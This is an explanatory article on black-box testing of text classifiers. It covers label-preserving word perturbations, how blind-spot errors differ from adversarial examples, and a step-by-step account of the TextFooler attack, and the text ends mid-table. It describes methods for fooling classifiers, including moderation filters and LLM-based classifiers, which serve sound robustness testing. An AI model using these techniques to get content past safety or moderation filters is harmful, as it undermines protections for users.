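# Finding a Text Classifier's Blind Spots with Black-Box Perturbations That Keep the True Label

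## High-confidence errors and why they are searched for before deployment

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, shops use them to sort reviews into positive and negative, and websites use them to filter toxic comments. Most classifiers also return a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the predicted class. The text's true label is the class a competent human reader would give it. A high-confidence error is a wrong prediction made at or above a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. Many researchers call these errors "unknown unknowns", and call low-confidence errors "known unknowns" because the low score gives a warning. A blind spot is a region or kind of input in which high-confidence errors cluster.

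High-confidence errors occur in content moderation. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model that outputs a probability of toxicity, using 142,658 online comments for which the share of human raters who found each one toxic was known. The model gave a score of 0.96 to a sarcastic comment about who was to blame for 49 deaths, although only 30 percent of raters had flagged it. If the majority verdict is the true label, a filter acting on that score would delete a comment that most readers would let stand. Across comments that the model scored at 0.97, the average share of raters who saw toxicity was 0.49. Rescaling the scores to fit the raters' verdicts cut the average gap on a natural sample of comments from 0.33 to 0.13. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement among people, and when raters split evenly, it is hard to say that a comment has a single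 true label.

People looking for such errors often have only black-box access, meaning they can send texts to the classifier and read its outputs but cannot see its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output). This is the case for anyone who rents a classifier through a web service. They usually cannot see the training data either, and their own texts may be quite different from it.

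### Why the usual checks miss them

The standard way to evaluate a classifier is to draw a random sample of texts, pay people to label them and count the wrong predictions. This gives a sound estimate of accuracy but is a poor way to find rare errors. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages, where it occurs on fewer than one page in a thousand. If the rate is exactly one in a thousand and the classifier is right on 95 percent of the pages in each class, a random sample of 20,000 pages contains about 20 pages of hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. To find that page, reviewers have to go through all 20,000, including about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged. The missed page may also have scored just below the cut-off, in which case the error is not a high-confidence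 one.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, note that a developer may never observe every failure mode, however long testing lasts. Their algorithm puts an upper bound on the probability that the next output will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They call these unseen kinds of failure "unknown unknowns", regardless of the system's confidence. The developer can stop testing once the bound is low enough, which helps in deciding when to release the system, but the bound does not show what the remaining failures are.

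The other common check is to have people review the predictions with low confidence. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, formalise this with two thresholds. The system automatically accepts cases above the upper threshold and rejects those below the lower one, and human reviewers check the rest. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the same practice for photographs, where a person checks whether the picture shows a cat only if the model is unsure. Much of active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling for training, also favours uncertain cases. Errors are usually more common among these cases, but high-confidence errors fall outside the range under review, so even careful reviewers will not find them this way.

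The share of errors missed by reviewing only low-confidence labels depends on the task. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model labeling texts for empathy gave 78 percent of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3 percent of those labels were correct. A team that reviewed only the other 22 percent would have missed at least two thirds of the mistakes. This was the clearest failure in the study, and on most of its tasks the confidence scores still had some value for ranking.

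Some of a classifier's errors come to light once it is in use. As Attenberg and colleagues point out, a customer will eventually report a fraudulent charge that a bank's model let through. But when a page of hate speech passes as harmless, usually nobody tells the firm that runs the classifier. This is the main reason to search for such errors deliberately, before anyone relies on the output.

### Why they cluster

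High-confidence errors often do not fall at random, so finding one can help locate others. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard example. Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell cats from dogs, using pictures in which all the cats are light (white or brown) and all the dogs are black. Nose shape and whiskers would separate the two classes, but colour alone does so perfectly, and nothing in the training data penalises the classifier for ignoring the other features. It will therefore label white dogs as cats with high confidence. These errors have the same cause, so the misclassified dogs share a visible property, their white coats.

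The same can happen with text. A sentiment classifier trained on reviews of electronics may learn that "unpredictable" marks a complaint, and then classify praise for a thriller's unpredictable plot as negative.

There is some evidence that real errors cluster. Attenberg and colleagues took errors that people had found in two web-page classifiers and trained new models to tell the missed pages from the wrongly flagged ones. The new models did this well on errors held out from training, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated oddities. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) found more mixed results in *FALCON-Discover*. They ranked predictions by signs of trouble, such as weak support from similar training examples, and measured what share of the errors made at a confidence of 0.9 or more fell within the top fifth of the ranking. On three of their seven datasets the share was between 67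 and 74 percent, compared with about 20 percent for a random fifth. On another it was 22 percent, and on one where such errors were scarce, an existing method did better than theirs. All seven datasets consist of tables rather than texts. Clustering therefore looks common enough to be worth exploiting, but a tester should not assume that a new classifier's errors will cluster.

### Searching through existing data

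In the earliest search described here, Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. Their first design paid a token amount for each submission and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error, which trusted human judges had to confirm. It did not work very well. Workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the next version showed them the classifier's prediction immediately. Workers then looked for easy errors, harmless pages that the classifier flagged, rather than the dangerous ones, hateful pages that it passed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final design split the task in two, one for each direction of error, and paid larger bonuses when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

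The workers' submissions were compared with a sample of pages spread evenly over the range of confidence scores, which already turns up more errors than a plain random sample. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27 percent of the pages workers submitted and 9 percent of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25 percent and 16 percent. The workers' percentages are somewhat inflated because workers saw the prediction before deciding whether to submit a page and could drop their failed attempts. More importantly, in a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100 percent confidence, while most errors in the sample lay near the decision boundary. Models trained on one group of errors were also of little use on the other, which suggests that the two methods found different kinds of errors.

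Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of where to look and left people only the job of labelling. Their method starts from a pool of unlabelled data and picks out everything that the classifier has put in one "critical" class, where a false positive would be costly, with confidence above 0.65. A human can label only a limited number of these items, in their experiments 20 percent. The value of asking for the label of an item x is

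u(x) = 1[true label of x ≠ critical class] − γ · cost(x)

where the first term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how heavily the cost of labelling counts. For texts, the cost rose with length.

The search has two stages. The first sorts the pool into groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence, and attaches a short description to each group. The second treats choosing among the groups as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payout rates. The algorithm draws one item from every group, then repeatedly picks the group with the best combination of average value so far and remaining uncertainty about that average. It therefore favors groups that have yielded errors but still samples groups it has rarely tried. Labeling an item removes it from its group, so the algorithm also gives a group's old results less weight the more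 the group has shrunk since.

The researchers tested this on three text datasets and on pictures of cats and dogs. Errors were more concentrated in their groups than in random groups of the same sizes, with entropy (a measure of how evenly the errors are spread) 32 to 37 percent lower. The full method also lost less value, relative to an ideal search, than random sampling or picking the least confident items in the pool. For the pictures and two of the text datasets, the researchers had created the blind spots by removing certain kinds of example from the training data. Errors in the third text dataset had a more natural cause, because the classifier learned from reviews of electronics and then judged reviews of books.

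A search of this kind has an obvious temptation, which is to find one rich pocket of errors and stay there. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, trace it to the decision to reward every error equally. Under that rule a near-copy of a known error is worth as much as the first sign of a new blind spot. Five errors bunched together count the same as five that mark out how far a blind spot extends, and a freak case counts the same as an error in a region full of ordinary inputs. They propose to score the whole set of errors found by how well it covers the pool:

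U = Σₓ confidence(x) · maxₛ similarity(x, s)

The sum is over all items x in the pool, and for each x, s is the most similar high-confidence error found so far. A second error that is very similar to a known one adds almost nothing to the sum.

Finding the best set is computationally intractable, but the score has diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. For scores like this, a greedy search given the location of every error would come within a constant factor of the optimum. In practice the errors are unknown, so the search estimates each item's chance of being an error, starting from the classifier's confidence and updating as labels come in, and picks the item with the highest expected gain in coverage. On the same four tasks, it scored 24 to 46 percent higher than the bandit search and reached on average 60.9 percent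 of the score of a greedy search given every error. The margin over the bandit is less impressive than it looks, because the bandit was built to maximise a different quantity. Still, the pictures returned support the complaint, since the first five errors from the best bandit policy were mostly tabby cats near a cage, while the greedy search returned a varied set.

Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) later retested both methods in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* and got less favorable results. They point out that a classifier with a confidence of 0.65 should be wrong about a third of the time, so some errors above that threshold are expected. On their one text dataset, both searches found fewer errors than the confidence scores alone would predict, and so did random sampling. The classifier showed little overconfidence on that dataset, so it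 may not have had much of a blind spot to find. They also cite earlier experiments in which the two searches and random sampling all picked similarly spread-out items, which casts some doubt on how much the reward for diversity matters in practice.

### From finding inputs to making them

All these searches can find errors only on examples already in the pool, however good the algorithm. If the pool contains no white dogs, searching it will not reveal that the classifier fails on white dogs. The workers in *Beat the Machine* could search the whole web, but they too could submit only existing pages. A company about to deploy a classifier usually has a few thousand past texts, and searching them may miss errors on the new texts its users will write.

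Making new inputs avoids this problem. In *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), crowd workers write examples that fit the classifier's apparent decision rules but belong to another class. A cheaper option is to automatically alter a seed text, whose true label is already known. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) gives an example from sentiment analysis, in which the seed is a message from someone who has been feeling sad for a long time. Replacing "sad" with "dejected" leaves a message that any reader would still call negative, yet the classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 0.94. This method can find the error even if "dejected" appears nowhere in the original dataset.

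The searches through existing data need a person to label every item they select, whereas an altered text can keep the label of its seed without being labelled again, provided the alteration has not changed the true label. If the procedure had replaced "sad" with "glad", the classifier's answer of "positive" would have been correct, and a tester who relied on the old label would have recorded a blind spot that did not exist.

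## What counts as a blind-spot error, and how it differs from an adversarial example

Lippmann and colleagues define high-confidence errors for both ordinary and altered texts. Given a text x with true label y, the classifier θ predicts a class θ(x) with confidence c. For an ordinary text, the prediction is a high-confidence error if θ(x) ≠ y and c ≥ τ, where τ is the confidence threshold.

An altered text has to meet a third condition. A perturbation method G turns the seed text x into a new text x̄ = G(x), and the classifier predicts a class for x̄ with confidence c. The prediction counts as a high-confidence error only if

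(1) θ(x̄) ≠ y,

(2) c ≥ τ, and

(3) the true label of x̄ is still y.

A blind-spot error occurs when the classifier gets the altered text wrong with high confidence, and a competent reader would put that text in the same class as the seed. Lippmann and colleagues set the confidence threshold τ at 0.65, the value Lakkaraju and colleagues had used. This is a fairly low threshold when there are two classes whose scores add up to 1, because the predicted class always scores at least 0.5. One such error is not enough to establish a blind spot.

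The third condition concerns the text's class, which is not the same as its meaning. In one attack from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), edits to a news item about the US Senate passing a bill on space tourism included changing the day of the vote from Wednesday to Thursday. The item now reports a different fact, but a classifier that sorts news by topic should still put it in the same class. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example of the reverse in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, with an imagined classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but may change its class.

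The same edit can also keep the label in one task and change it in another. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text about a person watching a nice film at home, which is edited so that the person watches it at a cinema. The sentiment is positive either way. But if the task is to decide whether the text supports the statement "I went out for the movie", the original contradicts the statement and the edited text supports it. A tester therefore needs to know exactly what the classes are to judge the third condition.

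### The usual definition of an adversarial example

Morris and colleagues drew on earlier work to write a general definition of an adversarial example in text. It starts from a text x that the model F classifies correctly. The attack looks for an altered text x_adv that achieves a goal and satisfies a list of constraints:

goal(F, x_adv) is true, and C₁(x, x_adv), …, Cₙ(x, x_adv) are all true.

The goal of an attack on a classifier is usually to get any wrong class, or sometimes a particular one. The constraints on the altered text fall into four groups: it should keep the original's meaning, be no less grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not make a reader suspect tampering. Not every attack needs all four. For instance, people who download an illegally shared PDF may know that someone altered it to get past a filter and not mind.

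This definition also aims to keep the true label. As Morris and colleagues explain, many attacks constrain the meaning precisely in order to keep the correct answer the same. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, make it an explicit requirement. They assume an oracle O that returns the true label of any text. Starting from a correctly classified text x, they call an allowed alteration x̃ a "fickle" adversarial example if

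f(x̃) ≠ f(x) and O(x̃) = O(x),

where f is the classifier. Since f(x) = O(x) to begin with, these two requirements together amount to the first and third conditions of Lippmann and colleagues. On paper, then, the two definitions agree about the label.

Blind-spot errors and adversarial examples differ in practice because no attack program has an oracle to supply the true label of an altered text. The program can compute a similarity score instead, and it accepts any altered text that scores above a threshold. TextFooler, a widely used attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, converts the original and altered texts into vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between them. The attack in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also uses similarity, which it combines with fluency in a quality score. It maximises that score, provided that the predicted class changes and the number of queries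 stays within a budget. The formula does not include the altered text's true label, which the researchers checked only afterwards by asking GPT-4o and ten volunteers to classify samples of the altered texts.

A similarity score is a poor way to check that a changed text keeps its true label, because the label can depend on a single word. Huang and colleagues found that BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on, gives "reject" and "accept" vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.846, where 1 is the maximum. In a long text, swapping one for the other would barely change the overall score, since all the other words stay the same. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also notes that earlier research suggests BERT handles negation badly, so a score built on it could rate a sentence and its negation as close in meaning.

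The confidence condition also separates blind-spot errors from ordinary adversarial examples. An ordinary attack succeeds once the predicted class changes, and many attacks stop there to alter as few words as possible. Their results can therefore lie just past the decision boundary, where the classifier scores two classes almost equally. Some attacks, including the one by Guo and colleagues, use only the predicted class and not its score, so a tester who uses them has to collect the confidence separately.

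An adversarial example must also be an altered version of a text that the classifier got right. Lippmann and colleagues include errors on unaltered texts, and for altered texts their three conditions do not mention the classifier's prediction on the seed. This omission matters little for counting errors, but a tester who wants to know what an edit did should check that the classifier got the seed right.

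The two kinds of search also have different aims. An attack on a seed ends when it finds one flip, and researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified seeds they flipped. Lippmann and colleagues use each flip to look for patterns in the errors. One of their side experiments suggests that the success rate can be a bad guide to the number of high-confidence errors. They trained several versions of an older type of neural network on film reviews and attacked each with TextFooler. One version learned from 2,500 randomly chosen reviews. Another learned from 2,438 reviews left after they removed those containing certain positive and negative words to try to create blind spots. The attack success rate was 78.56 percent on the first version and 73.94 percent on the second, so by that measure the second version was slightly harder to fool. But it made 9,231 high-confidence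 errors, compared with 3,785 for the first.

### Five cases

The table applies both definitions to five cases, with τ = 0.65. The first case is the previous section's message about someone who has been sad for a long time.

| Case | Prediction wrong? | Confidence at least 0.65? | True label of seed kept? | High-confidence error under the three conditions? | Adversarial example in the usual sense? |
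|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sad" becomes "dejected"; classifier answers positive at 0.94 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same edit and answer, at 0.55 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Riveting" becomes "baffling"; classifier answers negative | No | Makes no difference | No | No | No, though the attack counted it |
| Unaltered review, confidently misread | Yes | Yes | There is no seed | Yes (first two conditions only) | No |
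| "Difference" becomes "sameness"; classifier still answers duplicate at 0.976 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The "dejected" message satisfies both definitions if the classifier correctly labeled the seed negative. The 0.55 in the second row is invented for comparison. For a two-class classifier, that score is close to an even split, so a firm that has people review low-confidence predictions would probably catch the mistake. A normal attack would still count it as a full success.

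The third case is a real TextFooler output that Morris and colleagues give as an example of a broken constraint. The seed sentence, from a film review, praises a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In the altered version, the film is "baffling" and the romantic ride has become a "sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and most readers who could make sense of the sentence would probably agree with the new label. The altered sentence passed TextFooler's own similarity check, but it is not a valid adversarial example under Morris and colleagues' definition because the meaning has changed. Even a confidence of 0.99 would not make BERT's answer an error, because "negative" is the right label for the altered sentence.

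The simplest kind of high-confidence error is an unaltered review that the classifier mislabels, perhaps because the reviewer was being sarcastic. It does not meet Morris and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example, because nobody changed it and the classifier never labeled it correctly.

The last case is what Chen and colleagues call an "obstinate" adversarial example. For a correctly classified text x, an allowed alteration x̃ is obstinate if

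f(x̃) = f(x) and O(x̃) ≠ O(x).

The edit changes the true label, but the prediction stays the same. In their example, a classifier decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates. Both ask about the difference between analogue and digital systems, and the classifier correctly calls them duplicates with 92.2 percent confidence. The researchers changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, so the questions now ask for opposite things. The classifier still called them duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6 percent. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had earlier described the same kind of failure in image classifiers as "invariance-based" adversarial examples.

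Lippmann and colleagues' definition excludes the "sameness" answer, even though it is clearly wrong and confident. The answer would count if two users had typed the same pair of questions on their own, because an unaltered text has to meet only the first two conditions. But whether a prediction is wrong cannot depend on how the text came about. The third condition makes more sense as a rule about when a tester may treat the seed's label as evidence that the prediction on an altered text is wrong.

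### Why the true label must survive

After running a perturbation method, the tester has a labelled seed text, an altered text and the classifier's prediction for the altered text. Nobody has labelled the altered text, so the only reason to call the prediction wrong is that it differs from the seed's label. This is a good reason only if the altered text has the same true label as the seed.

Software testers know this as the oracle problem: it is easy to produce new inputs for a program, but often nothing is available to say what the correct output would be. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, study a common way around it. A metamorphic test relies on a rule of the form

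Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the relation Rᵢ holds between the two inputs, the relation Rₒ must hold between the two outputs. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, a classifier should put both in the same class. When it does not, at least one of the answers is wrong, even if the tester cannot say which. If the tester knows the label of the seed x₁, they can tell which answers are wrong, because x₂ has the same label and any other answer is an error. But if x₂ is not really a paraphrase, Rᵢ does not hold and both answers may be correct.

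With only two classes, if a perturbation changes the text's true label, as when "sad" became "glad", and the classifier's prediction flips too, the new prediction must be correct. With three or more classes, the new prediction might still be wrong, but its mismatch with the seed's label is no longer evidence of an error. Huang and colleagues call it a false alarm when the true label has changed and the classifier has answered correctly, but the tester still expects the old label.

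False alarms inflate the error count. Huang and colleagues used four perturbation methods to produce 8,000 altered texts for five classifiers, and the software reported 3,262 errors. Human readers judged 44 percent of a sample of 500 to be false alarms. If that rate held for all 3,262, about 1,800 would be real.

Selecting for high confidence could make this worse. A reasonably good sentiment classifier will label a message containing "glad" as positive with high confidence, so an edit from "sad" to "glad" gives a flip with a very high score. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, had a similar problem when they trained a text generator to fool a sentiment classifier. The generator tended to produce texts that the classifier placed in the opposite class with high confidence. To discourage changes to the real sentiment, they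 set the target score for the wrong class to about 0.6, closer to the decision boundary. That is a sensible fix for an ordinary attack, but a tester looking for high-confidence errors can't use it. If the tester ranks flips by confidence and reads none of them, some of the top entries may be texts that the classifier labelled correctly.

False alarms also cause harm when the tester tries to repair the classifier. The simplest repair is to add the altered texts to the training data with the labels of their seeds. If "sad" has become "glad" and the label is still negative, the classifier learns to treat "glad" as a sign of a negative text. Huang and colleagues retrained BERT on film reviews plus altered texts, with the altered texts making up 5 to 25 percent of the training data. When they picked the altered texts at random, accuracy on ordinary reviews and resistance to a later attack both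 dropped quickly as the share grew. Results were better at every share when they first ranked the altered texts by how well they kept the meaning and how natural they sounded. The random selection contained garbled sentences as well as false alarms, so wrong labels may not explain the whole difference.

### Could people simply relabel the altered texts?

One could object that none of this would matter if people relabelled the altered texts, because the tester could then compare each prediction with the new label and ignore the seed's label.

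Relabelling does establish the error. With a new human label, an altered text is like any other labelled text, and the first two conditions are enough. Relabelling costs money, but not necessarily a great deal. Huang and colleagues paid 300 pounds in total for three people to judge each of their 500 texts and answer four questions about it. Labelling every candidate would cost much more, because an attack tries many versions of a text before it settles on one. In the experiments of Lippmann and colleagues, TextFooler sent BERT an average of about 185 queries per film review. But a tester would need labels only for the final versions that the classifier appears to get confidently wrong, so cost alone is not a strong reason against relabelling.

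The stronger reason to require that edits keep the true label is that they make the comparison between seed and altered text more informative. If replacing "sad" with "dejected" leaves the correct answer the same but changes the classifier's answer, the classifier must be reacting to the new word in a way that it should not. If the edit also changes the true label, the classifier's answer ought to change. Suppose an edit turns a positive review neutral, and a three-class classifier labels it negative. That answer is wrong, but the pair does not show whether the new word misled the classifier or whether the classifier was already handling something else in the review wrongly.

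Lippmann and colleagues need informative pairs because their next step is to show a person or a language model the seed and the altered text and ask what might have caused the error. In one example, a film review complains that the director used stock footage in a "haphazard" manner, and the edit changes the word to "thoughtless". Both the person and the language model focused on the difference between the two adjectives. If the edit had turned the complaint into praise, the classifier's new answer would have been correct, and they would have had no error to explain. But even a pair that keeps its label may not point to a single cause. TextFooler changed an average of 4.59 percent of the words in the film reviews, which averaged 230 words, so it changed about ten words per review.

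Obstinate examples are an exception to this argument. They need a new label by definition, but the pair is still informative because it shows that the classifier ignored a change it should have responded to. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) groups them with other small edits meant to change the label, and cites an argument by Gardner and colleagues that such edits show where the correct boundary between the classes lies. Relabelling is the right approach for finding these errors, but it requires a separate search, since a program that looks for changed predictions will never return a text whose prediction stayed the same. People also have to confirm that the label really changed. Chen and colleagues made their obstinate examples by replacing words with antonyms, and they point out that this does not always change the label. For example, if a text says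 that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun, changing "great" to "bad" makes it strange, but it still supports the conclusion that we should do something outdoors. Both searches are worth running because Chen and colleagues found that training a model to resist fickle examples can make it more prone to obstinate ones.

### Ambiguous texts and mislabelled seeds

All three conditions assume that a text has one true label and that the tester knows it. Some texts have no single true label, such as the comments that divided the raters in Yadav's study. A classifier that makes a confident prediction on such a text may be overconfident, but it has not clearly chosen the wrong class.

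A search for errors is likely to turn up a disproportionate number of ambiguous texts. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), people labelled 100 items and marked 21 as uncertain. Five language models disagreed with the human label on 3.8 to 10.1 percent of the clear items and on 23.8 to 47.6 percent of the uncertain ones. The sample is small, but the gap is large for every model. It is safest to leave out seeds on which readers disagree.

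An edit can also make a clear text ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example of a relationship "worthy of our respect", which one method changed to "costly of our respect". They count this as a change from positive to negative but add that it confuses readers, and a tester could reasonably decide that it no longer has a clear label. In their study, two annotators with experience in language research reread 21 texts that the first readers had found hard or had put in three different classes, and 66 texts that the first readers had given a new label while saying that the meaning was much the same.

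A different problem arises when the text is clear but its label is wrong. According to *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a non-negligible number of reviews are mislabeled in IMDB, the film review dataset that Lippmann and colleagues and many others use. If a scathing review is labeled "positive" and the classifier confidently predicts "negative", the tester will record a high-confidence error even though the classifier is right.

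Bad labels can account for a large share of apparent errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that 11.8 percent of the labels were wrong or doubtful in a review of 40,000 scanned documents from a standard test set. Among the documents where a classifier's prediction differed from the label, that share rose to between 38.3 and 53.3 percent, depending on which of eleven classifiers was used. Few datasets of short texts are likely to be this bad, but the result shows how misleading a raw count of errors on unaltered texts could be.

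Automatic cleaning is only a partial remedy. One popular method, confident learning, uses a model's predicted probabilities to find labels that are probably wrong. It therefore treats a confident prediction that contradicts the label as evidence against the label, whereas a search for blind spots treats it as evidence against the classifier. *Confident Learning* (2019) reports that most of the top 20 Amazon reviews the method flagged as mislabelled were reasonable choices, but the exceptions were sarcastic reviews that the simple word-counting model had misread. Deleting every flagged review would have removed the kind of error that a search for blind spots is meant to find. The method also misses many wrong labels, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of those in the scanned documents.

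Someone has to read the texts to separate these cases. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), workers reread suspicious reviews from IMDB and Amazon. The researchers classed an error as correctable when at least three workers agreed on a new label, and recorded non-agreement when no label had a majority. A tester could treat seeds the same way, correcting the label in the first case and dropping the text in the second.

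Mislabelled seeds cause a less obvious error when the tester alters them. Suppose again that a scathing review carries the label "positive", and that this time the classifier also calls it positive. Because the prediction matches the label, the attack program changes words until the prediction becomes negative. It then records a success, although the classifier has gone from a wrong answer to a right one. If the edit kept the true label, a checker who asks only whether the two texts belong in the same class would approve the pair. A checker who classified the altered text without seeing the seed's label would reveal the mistake.

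## Choosing and running a perturbation method

Once a tester has seeds with reliable labels, the choice of how to alter the seeds depends largely on what the classifier returns.

### Scores or only labels

Some classifiers return a score for every class, and others return only the predicted class. Scores make the search much easier. Suppose a tester changes one word in a positive review and the positive score falls from 0.97 to 0.80. The prediction is still positive, but the tester knows the edit brought it closer to flipping and can keep that edit while trying others. With only the label, the tester sees "positive" both times, and nearly every small edit looks useless until one flips the prediction.

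Google's Perspective API, an example in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), returned a toxicity rating for any comment, but large language models used as classifiers often return only a class name. *From Insight to Exploit* points out that older word-swapping attacks need output probabilities, so they do not work directly on such a model. Label-only access also creates a problem specific to blind spots, because the tester cannot tell whether a wrong answer clears the confidence threshold.

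A search can still work using only the labels the classifier returns. One approach starts from a heavily altered text that the classifier already gets wrong, then restores as much of the original as it can while the classifier still gets it wrong. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, credit Maheshwary and colleagues with the first label-only attack on text. That attack used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a set of altered texts and favours the best ones. Later methods have mostly tried to use fewer queries.

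A tester can also train a stand-in, a model that imitates the target but also returns scores. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this with 50 texts in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*. They sent the texts to the target, turned each text and its predicted labels into a vector, grouped the vectors into clusters, and trained the stand-in to predict the cluster. They then altered texts to push the stand-in's prediction towards the most distant cluster, and tried the results on the target with a single query per text. The highest success rate was 50.81 percent, and the targets included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attack is designed only to change the label, and a language model may answer with a label that was not on the list, so a change from "joy" to "happy" could count as a success. A tester should map such answers onto the fixed classes before counting errors.

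The usefulness of a stand-in depends on how closely it resembles the target. Gao and colleagues altered texts to fool one recurrent network (an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word) and tried them on other recurrent networks trained for the same task. Accuracy fell from around 90 percent to between 20 and 50 percent. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), two older networks still correctly classified 84 and 85 percent of film reviews that had been altered to fool BERT. Bethany and colleagues found that word- and character-level attacks built on a stand-in succeeded at most 3.9 percent of the time against modern fact-checking systems. An altered text may fool only the stand-in, so the tester always has to check the final version on the target.

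### Replacing words with TextFooler

Few testers with access to scores need to write their own search program. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a free Python library of the same name that builds every attack from four parts. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, a transformation proposes edits, constraints reject unsuitable ones, and a search method chooses which edits to try and keep. The library came with 16 published attacks as "recipes". It works with any classifier that takes a list of texts and returns an array of scores, so testing a web service should take only a short piece of code that passes texts to it. It also stores the classifier's answers, which avoids paying twice for the same query. Lippmann and colleagues used TextAttack to run TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

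TextFooler, the method of Jin and colleagues, works as follows.

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word w in turn and records how far the score of the correct class Y falls: I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where X is the text and F_Y is the score for Y. If the deletion changes the prediction, the program adds the rise in the new class's score. It then removes stop words such as "the" from the ranking.
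2. **Find candidates.** For the top-ranked word, the program looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding, a table that gives every word a vector. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because they appear in similar contexts. TextFooler uses an embedding by Mrkšić and colleagues that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart.
3. **Filter the words.** The program drops candidates whose cosine similarity to the original word is below a cut-off, and candidates that are a different part of speech.
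4. **Filter the sentences.** It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the versions before and after the swap, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a passage into a vector. It drops candidates that make the similarity too low.
5. **Query the classifier.** If any remaining candidate flips the prediction, the program keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that gives the correct class the lowest score, and returns to step 2 with the next word in the ranking.

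If the words run out before the prediction flips, the attack on that seed has failed.

The cut-off in step 3 differs between versions. Jin and colleagues give 0.7, but the TextAttack recipe uses 0.5, the value Morris and colleagues also give for TextFooler in their study of adversarial examples. The lower cut-off allows looser synonyms, so anyone reporting results should state which one they used.

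The sentence filter in the TextAttack recipe also has two weaknesses. It compares stretches of 15 words and skips shorter texts, so those get only the word filters. It also compares each new version with the previous version instead of the seed, so a text can drift far from its seed in small steps that each pass the filter.

Much of TextFooler's effectiveness comes from ranking words by importance. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3 percent of one-sentence film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5 percent when they used the ranking. This gives some idea of how much less effective TextFooler would be with access only to predicted labels. Deleting one word usually doesn't change the predicted label, so most words would tie for importance.

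Turning off the sentence filter lowered BERT's accuracy further, from 11.5 to 6.2 percent, but it also allowed worse substitutes. In a review that called computer-animated faces "expressive", TextFooler replaced that word with "affective" when the filter was on and "diction" when it was off. Even with the filter on, TextFooler can substitute a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when it changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money".

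### One sentence through TextFooler

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the seed is "A charming film with a clever script" and its true label is positive. The classifier gives it a positive score of 0.97, and the program then deletes each word in turn. Three of the seven words are stop words, which leaves four in the ranking.

| Word deleted | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
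| charming | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| clever | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| script | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The program starts with "charming". Suppose its neighbours in the embedding include these five, and that the cut-off for word similarity is 0.5.

| Candidate | Similarity to "charming" | Result of the word filters | Positive score of the new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| delightful | 0.78 | Passes | 0.98 |
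| charm | 0.71 | Fails, because it is a noun | Not sent |
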